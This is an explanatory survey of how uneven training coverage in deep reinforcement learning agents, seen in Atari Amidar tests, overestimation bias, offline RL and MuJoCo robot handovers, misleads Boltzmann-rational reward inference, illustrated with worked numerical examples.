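# Uneven skill in trained neural policies and its effect on reward inference

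## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the assumption of even skill

Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, means working out an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later. Reward inference is useful when nobody can write the reward down, or when someone wants to know what an existing agent is pursuing. For instance, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) take this to be the largest published application so far.

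Any method that infers a reward from behaviour needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. Without one, every reward fits every behaviour, since the agent might be bad at pursuing that reward. The usual assumption is that a single number describes the agent's reliability in every situation. This is doubtful for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because training takes it through some situations millions of times and through others hardly at all. An observer who assumes even skill may mistake the network's errors for preferences.

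### The Boltzmann-rational model

A cyclist rides home from work every evening. Her state is her location. At one junction, her actions are to take the main road or the canal path. Her policy is the rule, possibly partly random, that she uses to pick an action in each state. The reward function scores each stretch of the ride. An observer is considering two possible reward functions. One assumes she is in a hurry and subtracts a quarter of a point for every minute. The other assumes she wants quiet and subtracts one point for taking the main road, but nothing for time.

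The action value Q*(s,a) is the total future reward she can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. The main road takes ten minutes from the junction and the canal path fourteen, so under the hurry reward the two values are −2.5 and −3.5. Under the quiet reward they are −1 and 0. In general, writing r(s,a) for the reward, s′ for the next state and γ for a discount factor that shrinks later rewards (the cyclist's ride is short enough to set it to 1),

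Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)], where V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) available in s.

The Boltzmann-rational model turns these values into choice probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the cyclist chooses between the roads at random. With a gap of one point between them, she takes the better road 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. As β goes to infinity she always takes the better road, however small its advantage. At moderate values of β, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If the gap were five points instead of one, then at β = 1 she would take the worse road on fewer than one evening in a hundred. The probability of a mistake falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows, which will matter for agents that regularly make large mistakes.

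To infer the reward, the observer runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule. For each candidate R,

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i exp(β Q*(s_i,a_i; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s_i,b; R)).

How strongly a record of behaviour counts as evidence depends on the observer's β. Suppose the cyclist takes the canal path on eight evenings out of ten. Each canal choice multiplies the odds in favour of "quiet" by e^β and each main-road choice divides them by the same factor, so ten evenings multiply the odds by e^(6β). That factor is about 400 to 1 at β = 1 but less than 2 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0 the rides carry no information. At infinite β both candidates are eliminated, because each assigns zero probability to a choice she made.

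Some randomness in an agent's choices can help an observer infer its reward. A perfect cyclist in a hurry takes the main road whether it saves four minutes or forty, but a Boltzmann-rational cyclist takes it more often when it saves more time, so the observer can estimate the size of the difference from how often the cyclist chooses each road. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that there are one-state problems in which a perfect policy carries no information about the reward and a Boltzmann policy determines it completely. The observer can learn less in problems with many states, where choices determine only the differences between action values. Adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward, for any function h of the state, does not change the policy, so some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer's model of the agent's skill is exactly right.

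### Where the single β came from

The formula is older than reinforcement learning. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. The Boltzmann-rational model is the case in which the weight is exp(βQ).

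Economists arrived at the same Boltzmann-rational model by assuming that the agent chooses perfectly. In Rawat and Rust's description, the agent adds a random shock, unseen by the observer, to each action's value and takes the action with the highest sum. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (the limiting distribution of the largest of many draws) and all have the same scale σ, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer, with a single β = 1/σ.

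In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into reward inference, using it to infer a probability distribution over rewards. Their coefficient represents the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose high-value actions. It has a subscript for the expert but none for the state, so it can vary between experts but not between states. They also assumed that the expert's policy does not change over time, and therefore treated the observations as independent of one another given the reward. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and some of the demonstrations came from learners whose training they had stopped slightly short of the optimal policy. The method recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. This test is the closest the early work comes to studying uneven skill, since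 a partly trained learner has presumably mastered some states and not others. But they scored the recovered rewards over all states at once, so the results do not show whether the errors were concentrated in the states where the learner had practised least.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The model needs no separate β because the overall size of the reward weights determines how strongly it favours paths with higher reward. It differs from the action-by-action model when routes branch unevenly. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn, the path model gives each a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives 50% to the lone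 route and 25% to each of the others. On held-out trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model. This improvement does not come from modelling local knowledge, since both models use one scale for a network of more than 300,000 road segments, however well or badly the drivers knew each of them.

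So far the single β looks like a convenience. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from axioms, and the derivation makes it possible to see exactly where the uniformity enters. Pitis starts with one choice rule, which turns any list of action values into probabilities and applies in every state. The rule has to meet two conditions: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and a better action is always more probable than a worse one. Write the ratio as ψ(d), where d is the difference in value. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so

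ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which give the Boltzmann formula. With only two actions, as in the cyclist's case, there is no third ratio to constrain ψ, so other increasing functions also work. Pitis uses further axioms, about the value of having a choice, to derive a matching definition of the values. Under this definition, Q includes the effect of the agent's own later randomness and a bonus for it, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's Q* is calculated as if the agent acts optimally after the first step.

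The same β holds in every state because Pitis applied the same rule in every state. If each state could have its own rule, the argument about ratios would still hold within each state, but it would give each one its own β(s), and these need not be equal. Even skill is therefore an assumption of the derivation. The assumption is reasonable for its purpose, since Pitis offers the axioms as guidance for designing an agent, but the axioms are not evidence about agents that have already been trained. The paper also shows that the agent's actual return never falls as β rises, which justifies treating β as a measure of skill. It further shows that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from choices, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged.

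### How training leaves a network uneven

Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q*(s,a) and after every step moves it towards r + γ max_b Q(s′,b), the reward just received plus the discounted best current estimate for the next state. In a small problem, the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and they converge on the true values if the algorithm keeps visiting every pair. A video game has far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes all the estimates from one set of weights.

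Deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, trains the agent in a loop. The agent plays, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The program stores the steps in a buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between each estimate and its target. The agent then plays with the updated network and adds new steps to the buffer. It therefore trains on the states that its own policy visits, and that policy keeps changing. States that only an unskilled agent reaches may drop out of the data once the agent improves, and states deep in the game appear only after it has learned to reach them.

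Training coverage is how often, or how densely, the agent visited a state or similar states during training. In a small problem, it is the visit count n(s). When states are images or joint angles, they rarely recur exactly, so a density replaces the count. For a single policy, Rawat and Rust give the discounted occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times the policy reaches a state and takes a given action, with later visits weighted less. Coverage here adds up such visits over all the policies the agent went through in training. Similarity is the difficult part of this definition because it depends on the network.

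Function-approximation error is the error a network makes because it estimates values or actions for all states with shared parameters and limited data. The training objective is an average over the buffer. A state missing from the buffer contributes nothing to that average, so its estimate depends on weights fitted to other states. A rare state contributes a little, but updates that improve the estimates for common states may make its estimate worse again. One would therefore expect the largest errors where data are thin. But Zhang and colleagues (2023), as reported by Rawat and Rust, proved that under certain conditions the error shrinks in all states together as the buffer grows. The main condition is that the network can represent the true values exactly. Researchers usually cannot check this for a working agent, so they have to measure where its errors lie.

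An error in the values need not be an error in behaviour. A network that overrates every action in a state by the same amount still picks the best one. Competence is about the choices, and its measure here is the gap between the optimal value of a state and the value that the agent's policy π achieves from it,

V*(s) − V^π(s),

under the reward on which the agent trained. A gap of zero is full competence. Ramachandran and Amir used the same difference to score the policies that their observer derived. It has one trap. The gap in a state equals the sum, over the whole run that follows, of what each choice throws away:

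V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

An agent can thus have a large gap in a state where it chooses optimally, because it makes mistakes in the states that follow. To find where a mistake occurs, one has to look at the single term V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

### Noise and repeated error

In the Boltzmann-rational model, mistakes are noise. The agent draws its action independently on each visit to a state, and if β is above zero, it chooses the better action more often in the long run. A trained network with fixed weights produces the same estimates from the same input, so an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate repeats any mistake on every visit. Some networks output probabilities and draw actions from them, so their behaviour varies. But the probabilities for a given input are still fixed, and if the worse action has the higher one, longer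 observation will only strengthen the evidence that the agent favours it.

Roadworks now send the cyclist to a junction she does not know. She is in a hurry, but every evening she takes the slower street because it looks like the shortcut she uses elsewhere. An observer who uses the β that suited the familiar junction concludes that she likes the slower street, and becomes more confident each evening because the formula treats every choice as independent evidence. A lower β for the unfamiliar junction would weaken that conclusion but still describe her badly, because a β near zero predicts that she takes each street about half the time, and she takes the same one every evening.

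Chan and colleagues measured how much this kind of mismatch harms reward inference, using simulated agents whose planning had a known bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead. In twenty random problems of ten states each, an observer used exact Bayesian inference to weigh 64 candidate rewards. When the observer modelled a systematic bias as Boltzmann noise, its estimate of the reward could be worse than its prior, before seeing any behaviour. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much less harm. None of the agents was a neural network, and each had the same bias in every state, so the experiment shows the harm of treating repeated error as noise but not how much uneven coverage adds to it.

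For a trained network, the question is what an observer would get wrong about its reward by assuming even skill, and which model of its competence would lead to fewer mistakes. Giving less weight to behaviour in states that training barely covered may be enough. Or the observer may have to predict the network's errors, which takes far more knowledge of how it came to make them.

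## An Atari agent moved off its usual path, and the values it overestimates

Researchers can find the limits of a trained network's skill by placing the agent in states that its training did not cover. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with an agent trained to play the Atari game Amidar. After small changes to the board, the agent often stood still, and its network overestimated the value of the new positions. An observer who assumed the agent was equally skilled in every state would interpret the standing still as evidence of the agent's goals.

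### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and scores the first time it covers each one, while five enemies patrol the same grid. Touching an enemy ends the run. The game has no randomness. The player and the enemies always start in the same places, and the enemies move on a fixed schedule. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value therefore plays the same game every time. During training, occasional random actions take it to some positions near this path, but much of the game stays unfamiliar.

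Witty and colleagues divide the valid states of a game into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but the agent's own normally does not. Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no policy can reach them from the usual start. In their example of an unreachable state, an agent on a small grid moves right at every step. It can never reach the upper left corner from its fixed start, although an agent placed there could still get to the goal.

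Under their definition, an agent performs well in a state if the return it predicts is close to the return it then obtains, and that return is close to the best possible. The first condition limits value-estimation error, and the second limits the competence gap V*(s) − V^π(s). An ordinary benchmark score covers only on-policy states. Off-policy states are a harder test, but a plain table of values could pass it if training visited every reachable state, and a table doesn't have general skill. Testing on unreachable states rules this out, because training can't have visited them.

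Nobody knows V* for Amidar, so the experiments used the total reward the agent collected. A low total can mean that the agent is playing badly or that the position is poor. To tell these apart, Witty and colleagues trained separate benchmark agents on each kind of altered game and recorded how much reward they could collect.

### How the experiment moved the agent

The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. For "human starts", four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from one of 75 recordings at a point between 100 and 900 steps in. For "agent swaps", one of five other trained agents, with different network sizes or training, played the opening. In the third method, the agent played its own opening, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then went back to its policy.

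Creating unreachable states required changing the game itself, which the original Atari program does not allow. Witty and colleagues therefore wrote a close copy of Amidar, called Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can rearrange the board before play. They made five kinds of change. The right-hand column gives the benchmark agent's total reward as a share of the baseline agent's.

| Change before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward |
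|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment at a random place | 94% |
| Start the player at a random free spot, at least one tile from any enemy | 90% |
| Fill in between one and four segments in advance | 77% |
| Move one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its route | 74% |
| Remove between one and four enemies | 14% |

*Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the shorter workshop version of the study by Witty, Lee and colleagues, explains why the agent cannot have met these states before. The ordinary game is deterministic and always opens the same way, so no sequence of moves leads to an opening position with, for example, one segment already filled.

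The benchmark agents show that four of the five altered games are playable. The exception is the version with enemies removed, where the benchmark agent scored 14%. This is puzzling, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. That agent may have trained badly, but its score gives no evidence that a practised agent could do well in that version.

The agent tested was strong for its time. It used deep Q-learning with three later improvements, including the double-Q correction, which was designed to stop the network from overestimating values. Its input was the last four frames in greyscale, and it had five movement actions.

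### The agent stands still

In one demonstration, the researchers filled in a single segment before play. Although this brought the agent closer to finishing the level, it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. It did worst when the board began with filled segments or the player began in a random place. In these games it mostly stayed still, and often the run ended before it had covered one segment. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward in the same two conditions, so high rewards were still possible.

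A Boltzmann observer would draw strong conclusions from this idleness. Under the true reward, waiting for one step loses little, because the agent could still play perfectly afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten points of discounted reward ahead, it loses a tenth of a point. Gaps this small probably separate many of the choices on the agent's usual path too, and there it chooses reliably, so an observer who fits β to familiar play might arrive at a value around 30. At that β, a gap of a tenth of a point makes the better of two actions 95% likely. Ten waits in a row are then more than ten billion times less likely under the true reward than under a reward that makes moving and waiting equally good. If the observer's candidates include more complicated rewards, an incorrect one that gives points for segments only on the ordinary board will fit everything the agent does.

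In ordinary games, the agent's value estimates were close to the returns it obtained, with errors scattered about evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were always too high. Across the conditions, the agent earned less reward as the overestimate grew.

Witty and colleagues also measured how far the test states lay from the training data in the network's internal representation. The last layer before the output turns each screen into a list of numbers, and screens with similar lists produce similar outputs. The agent collected less reward in conditions whose states lay further from the training states on this measure, and random starts and filled segments lay furthest away. The distance gives a rough measure of training coverage in a game where exact states rarely recur. An observer with access to the network and a sample of its training states could compute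 it and trust the agent's behaviour less in distant states. The method would miss another failure that Witty and colleagues mention, in which a network maps a new state close to a familiar one although the two call for different actions.

The agent's reward levelled off at around 50 million actions, but copies saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million did slightly better in unfamiliar states than the finished agent. Models in which an agent's errors shrink with each visit to a state, which a later section covers, would not predict this. Halving the fully connected layers also helped. The largest gain came from broadening the agent's experience by starting every training episode with 50 random actions. An agent trained this way collected almost twice as much reward as the baseline agent from human starts and in all five altered games. With one enemy displaced, it came close to the benchmark agent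 trained on that exact change.

That comparison is useful for reward inference because both agents trained on the same reward but practised different states. An observer who watches them in the same altered game and assumes they are equally skilled would have to attribute the difference in their play to different rewards.

The study is limited as evidence about uneven skill in general because it covers one game and one family of algorithms, and its altered states do not come from any real use of the agent. It also does not establish what the broader training changed inside the network. When the researchers froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps with enemies that followed a new rule, the agents with more varied experience had no consistent advantage.

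### Tests on newer agents

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the finding about scores across many more games, testing several kinds of agent on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the alterations make the game easier or change only its appearance. Two of them are versions of Amidar which, judging by their names, redraw the player as a paint roller and the enemies as pigs. The plain deep Q-network's score fell from 867 to 71 with the paint roller and to 480 with the pigs. An agent trained with PPO, which learns action probabilities directly, fell from 1,052 to 271 with the paint roller but rose to 1,313 with the pigs. A third agent, a recent variant of deep Q-learning, scored higher with the paint roller (529) than with the pigs (70). So an observer cannot tell from a change to the game how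 much it will disturb a given network.

About 130 people each played one game, first in its ordinary form and then in an altered form. Average human scores fell on only two of the 15 games, and Amidar was not one of them, while the agents' scores collapsed on most of the games. Practice may account for part of the human improvement, since everyone played the altered version second.

In Pong, the cause of the failure is fairly clear. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer roughly where the ball is from the paddle's position, and earlier work had shown that agents come to rely on it. When Blüml and colleagues held the paddle still after it returned the ball, the deep Q-network went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. Its strategy had been good in every state it normally met because the paddle and the ball moved together in those states. Random play loses by about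 21 points, so an observer could describe the agent's overall result with a lower β, but that would not predict the individual mistakes, which depend on where the paddle stops.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in a form that researchers can easily modify. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, which did not include Amidar, and tested them on modified versions. Most agents did worse on the modified versions, and few improved. Both newer studies measured scores but not value estimates, so they support the 2018 finding about competence but do not test the one about overestimation.

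### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Overestimation bias is the upward error that comes from taking the maximum over noisy value estimates. Q-learning takes this maximum in the target of every update. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the error in a simple case where a state offers m actions of equal true value. Each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. The errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased, but the maximum is always the estimate with the largest error.

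The average of the largest error follows from a picture. The m errors are points on a line of length 2ε, and they cut it into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2ε/(m+1). The largest error lies one gap below the top, so on average it is

ε − 2ε/(m+1) = ε(m−1)/(m+1).

The bias is zero with one action, ε/3 with two, and 2ε/3 with five, as in Amidar, and it approaches ε as the number of actions grows. The update multiplies this bias by γ. If one action is so much better than the rest that the maximum always falls on it despite the errors, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

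Each update passes the error back one state, and that state's estimate then enters the target for the state before it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates must be for an agent to learn a 60-step path with five actions at each step and a single reward of 1 at the end. Under worst-case assumptions about how the errors add up, they found that Q-learning should fail if ε exceeds about 0.009. In a simulated robot task, some of their networks overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

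Even errors that aren't random can make the highest value estimate too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if a state's m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For five actions with a root-mean-square error of 5, that is at least 2.5. They also showed how thin coverage produces the bias. They took ten actions with the same true value in every state and fitted a curve for each action to exact samples of that value, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The curves were sometimes too high and sometimes too low at the omitted states, and the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve matched the sampled states better but overestimated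 more between them.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the standard deep Q-network overestimated its returns by varying amounts in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates climbed. In Pong, it overestimated slightly and still played optimally.

The remedy is to stop using the same estimates for two jobs. In ordinary Q-learning, an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive, and the update then uses that same inflated estimate as the action's value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010 for tables of values, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value:

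target = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax_a Q₁(s′,a)).

If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that Q₁ overrates by chance gets an unbiased value from Q₂. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, avoids training a second network by using an older copy of the first as Q₂. Deep Q-learning already keeps this copy to steady its training targets. The copy shares many of the network's errors, and the two are identical immediately after each refresh. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the correction as partial. Across the 49 games, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. On Amidar, it scored 702 points, compared with 740 for the uncorrected network.

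The Amidar agent in the 2018 study already used Double DQN and still overestimated every kind of unfamiliar state. The remaining error may come from bias that Double DQN does not remove. A simpler possibility is that the network gives an altered board roughly the value of the ordinary board it resembles, and the agent then fails to collect that value because it stands still. In that case, the estimate would be too high even if no maximum had ever inflated it. Witty and colleagues compared only predictions with returns, so their measurements do not separate the two causes.

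### When the best action is the least likely

The effect of this bias on reward inference is easiest to see in a single state with five actions. The agent has tried one action many times in training, and its network correctly estimates that action's value as 1. The agent has rarely tried the other four. They are worth 0, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

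The agent chooses the well-tried action only if all four of the other estimates come out below 1. Each does so with probability 0.579, so about 11% (0.579⁴) of agents trained this way will choose the best action, and about 22% will choose each of the worthless ones. Random choice would pick the best action 20% of the time.

No nonnegative β can reproduce these frequencies. The Boltzmann formula gives the best action a probability of e^β/(e^β + 4), which is 20% at β = 0 and increases with β. Matching 11% requires a β of about −0.7, which would describe agents that prefer lower-value actions.

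An observer who does not know the reward will infer the wrong one. With β fixed at 1, the difference in value that best explains the choices is the logarithm of 11.3/22.2, so the observer infers that the well-tried action is worth about 0.7 less than each of the others, when it is actually worth 1 more. A larger β shrinks the inferred difference but does not correct its sign. Watching more agents only makes the observer more confident in this wrong estimate. An observer who instead knew the reward and fitted β would estimate β as zero and conclude that the agents choose at random.

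The economists' derivation of the Boltzmann formula assumes that the shocks to all actions have the same scale, but here one action's estimate has no error and the other four have large errors. If all five estimates were equally noisy, the agent would choose the best action more often than any other. The number of rarely tried actions also matters. With only one, the agent would still choose the well-tried action 58% of the time. With four, it in effect compares a known value with the highest of four noisy estimates, which averages about 5.1.

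Someone who studies a single trained network sees only one outcome of this random process, repeated on every visit. In 89% of cases the repeated action is worthless, but a Boltzmann observer becomes more confident with each repetition that it is the best one.

An observer who models how the agent chooses draws a much weaker conclusion. Suppose the observer knows the size of each estimate's error and compares the true reward with one under which all five actions are worth nothing. One particular rarely tried action has a 22.2% chance of being chosen under the true reward and a 23.4% chance under the alternative. Seeing the agent choose it should therefore lower the odds of the true reward by only about 5%, and further visits by the same network should not change them at all. Seeing it choose the well-tried action would favour the true reward by a factor of 1.8. But the observer can't calculate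 any of this from a record of the agent's behaviour alone, because the record doesn't show how uncertain the network's estimate of each action was.

### Online visits, fixed datasets and pessimism

The agent in the example has not yet acted on its estimates. If it keeps learning while it acts, it tends to correct its overestimates. It takes an overrated action, receives no reward, lowers its estimate, and moves on to the next overrated action. Once all four estimates have fallen below 1, it settles on the well-tried action. It does not correct underestimates in this way, because it seldom tries an action that looks bad. It also corrects overestimates only in the states it visits, which would explain why predictions in Amidar were about right on the agent's usual path and too high everywhere else.

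An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), by Fujimoto and colleagues, examines extrapolation error, which occurs when a network assigns values to actions that its data do not cover. These values can be arbitrarily wrong even when the network is accurate where it has data. A standard algorithm picks the highest estimate regardless of its accuracy, which spreads the error to the values of states that the data do cover. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. They did worse than both a deep Q-network that learned online and the policy that had produced the data. The algorithms that did not account for extrapolation error had unstable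 value estimates.

Observing such an agent is like the five-action example, except that the agent never corrects its overestimates. It heads for whatever is missing from its data and it happens to overrate, so the observer infers that it prefers the unfamiliar.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose restricting the agent to actions like those in its data. A second network learns which actions are likely in each state, and the agent chooses among those. This prevents the worst errors, but it also makes the agent resemble the person or program that produced the data. An observer may then attribute their preferences to the agent.

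Other methods make the estimates pessimistic. TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint movements, trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. If an action's true value is 0 and each network's estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 5, the lower estimate averages about −2.8. Conservative Q-learning, which is meant for fixed datasets, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

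Suppose an algorithm of this kind subtracts 10 points from the estimate of every rarely tried action in the example. The table compares the true advantage of the well-tried action with the advantage an observer would infer from many agents at β = 1.

| Training | True advantage | Share of agents choosing it | Inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rivals worth 0 | 1 | 11% | −0.7 |
| Penalty of 10, rivals worth 0 | 1 | 95% | 4.2 |
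| Penalty of 10, rivals worth 3 | −2 | 80% | 2.8 |

When the penalty is applied and the rival actions are worthless, the agents behave well and the observer correctly infers which option they prefer, but infers a difference four times too large. When the rarely tried actions are better, most of the agents still avoid them, and the observer mistakes their lack of practice for dislike. An observer could make the same mistake with the walking robots in the next section, whose value networks give low values to unfamiliar states.

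The direction of the observer's error therefore depends on the training algorithm. One agent can appear to seek the unfamiliar while another, with the same reward and the same gaps in its experience, appears to avoid it. Lowering β in poorly covered states would weaken both false conclusions without correcting either. To correct them, the observer must know whether training left the unfamiliar actions overrated or underrated.

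## Walking robots that take over from one another

When an agent fails in an unfamiliar state, the state may be the cause. A robot that is already toppling will fall whatever controls it. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues had to train a benchmark agent for each kind of altered game to show that good play was still possible. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) uses a check that requires less work. One trained agent controls a simulated robot, and a second agent, trained separately on the same task, takes over from a state in the middle of that run. The first agent had carried on successfully from that state, so the state was manageable, but many of the agents that took over fell.

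### The handover

Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if it lies on a run with a high total reward and the run continues for at least L more steps, with L set to 500. The first agent's return from that state is a lower bound on the optimal value V*(s), so if the second agent collects much less reward from the same state, the difference is a lower bound on its competence gap. Some controllable states may still be harder than others.

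The experiment used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, each with a different robot: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the simulator ends it early if the robot falls, which counts as a failure. Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each task, 160 in all. The algorithms were PPO, a version of PPO made robust to small disturbances in its observations, TD3, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Each agent produced 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns, sampled five states from each run, and started the other agents from those states.

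The table gives the percentage of starts that ended in a fall, first from the agents' own states and then from the states of other agents trained with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC, own | SAC, others' | TD3, own | TD3, others' | PPO, own | PPO, others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 38.0 | 0.62 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 | 26.9 | 0.31 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 32.6 | 0.53 | 19.8 | 0.85 | 56.5 |
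| Ant | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The ant is the mild exception, probably because a four-legged robot is easier to keep upright. The failure rate was highest when TD3 agents took over the humanoid from the hardened PPO agents, with 96.2% of starts failing. Results vary widely around the averages. For SAC, the standard deviation around the 38.0% average is 34 percentage points.

Lan and colleagues also let SAC agents in Humanoid continue after a fall, and counted a run as failed only if it earned less than 1,500 points in 500 steps, when about 2,800 was normal. About 33% of runs still failed, so an overly strict definition of falling does not explain the earlier results. The failure rate also depends on how difficult the states are. When the first agents came from SAC training with randomly chosen settings, the failure rate of ordinary SAC agents dropped from 38.0% to 16.6%. Lan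 and colleagues suggest that some of these first agents ran more slowly, which made the handover easier.

### Same reward, different posture

Each SAC agent keeps the humanoid balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differs from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to move the body from the previous agent's posture to its own without losing balance. Most falls happen within 100 steps of the handover, which fits this account. Lan and colleagues also plotted states from six humanoid agents in two dimensions, using a method that places similar states close together. The agents' states formed clusters with almost no overlap, even for agents trained with the same algorithm.

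An observer who assumed even skill would treat the falls as choices. In the Humanoid states where SAC agents fell after taking over from other SAC agents, the first agents collected an average of 2,829 points over 500 steps when they continued, and the new agents collected 319. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first agents' returns come to about 560 points if the reward arrived evenly, while the new agents' returns cannot exceed 319. The competence gap is therefore at least 240 points, and the actions before an average fall must together lose that much. Even at β = 0.1, the Boltzmann-rational model makes such a sequence more than 20 billion (e^24) times less likely than the best actions in the same states. A reward that penalises the first agent's posture would explain the fall far better than the true reward.

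More practice in unfamiliar states greatly reduces the falls. Lan and colleagues start about 90% of training runs from states that the agent reached earlier in training and that were followed by high rewards. Each of these runs lasts 100 steps. The program chooses each starting state by drawing five candidates and taking the one with the lowest value according to the agent's value network. After three million steps of training on the humanoid, SAC agents trained this way failed from 5.8% of other SAC agents' states, compared with 38.0% without the method. Their ordinary performance did not suffer. When the program picked the old states at random, the failure rate was 19.7%.

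Old data did not help much unless the agent also practised from the old states. When an SAC agent kept all its past steps in the buffer instead of the latest million, it still failed from 34.1% of the states. The old states did not cover all the other agents' postures, so restarting from them seems to have taught a more general recovery skill. A measure of training coverage based on the buffer alone could miss this difference.

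Even the improved agents each return the robot to their own posture after every handover. Observers could easily infer that the reward favors this posture, and each recovery would make them more confident. The agents are now competent in these states, so a better model of their competence would not correct the mistake. Comparing several agents trained on the same reward would help, because their postures differ.

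### Why the values are low here and high in Amidar

SAC trains an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their values. Lan and colleagues recorded the critic's estimate for the action the actor chose at the handover. In Humanoid, this estimate averaged 590 in the agents' own states. The table gives the averages in other agents' states, grouped by what happened next.

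| Algorithm of the first agent | SAC agent then fell | SAC agent kept running |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 103 | 305 |
| TD3 | 145 | 261 |
| PPO | 81 | 270 |
| Hardened PPO | 50 | 140 |

For each kind of first agent, the critic's values were lower in states where the SAC agent then fell than in states where it succeeded. But the values were too low even where it succeeded. In the 500 steps after a successful handover from another SAC agent, the new agent collected 2,733 points on average. If that reward arrived evenly, its discounted total would be about 540 at a discount factor of 0.99, but the critic's average value was 305. In Amidar, by contrast, the network overestimated the value of every kind of unfamiliar state.

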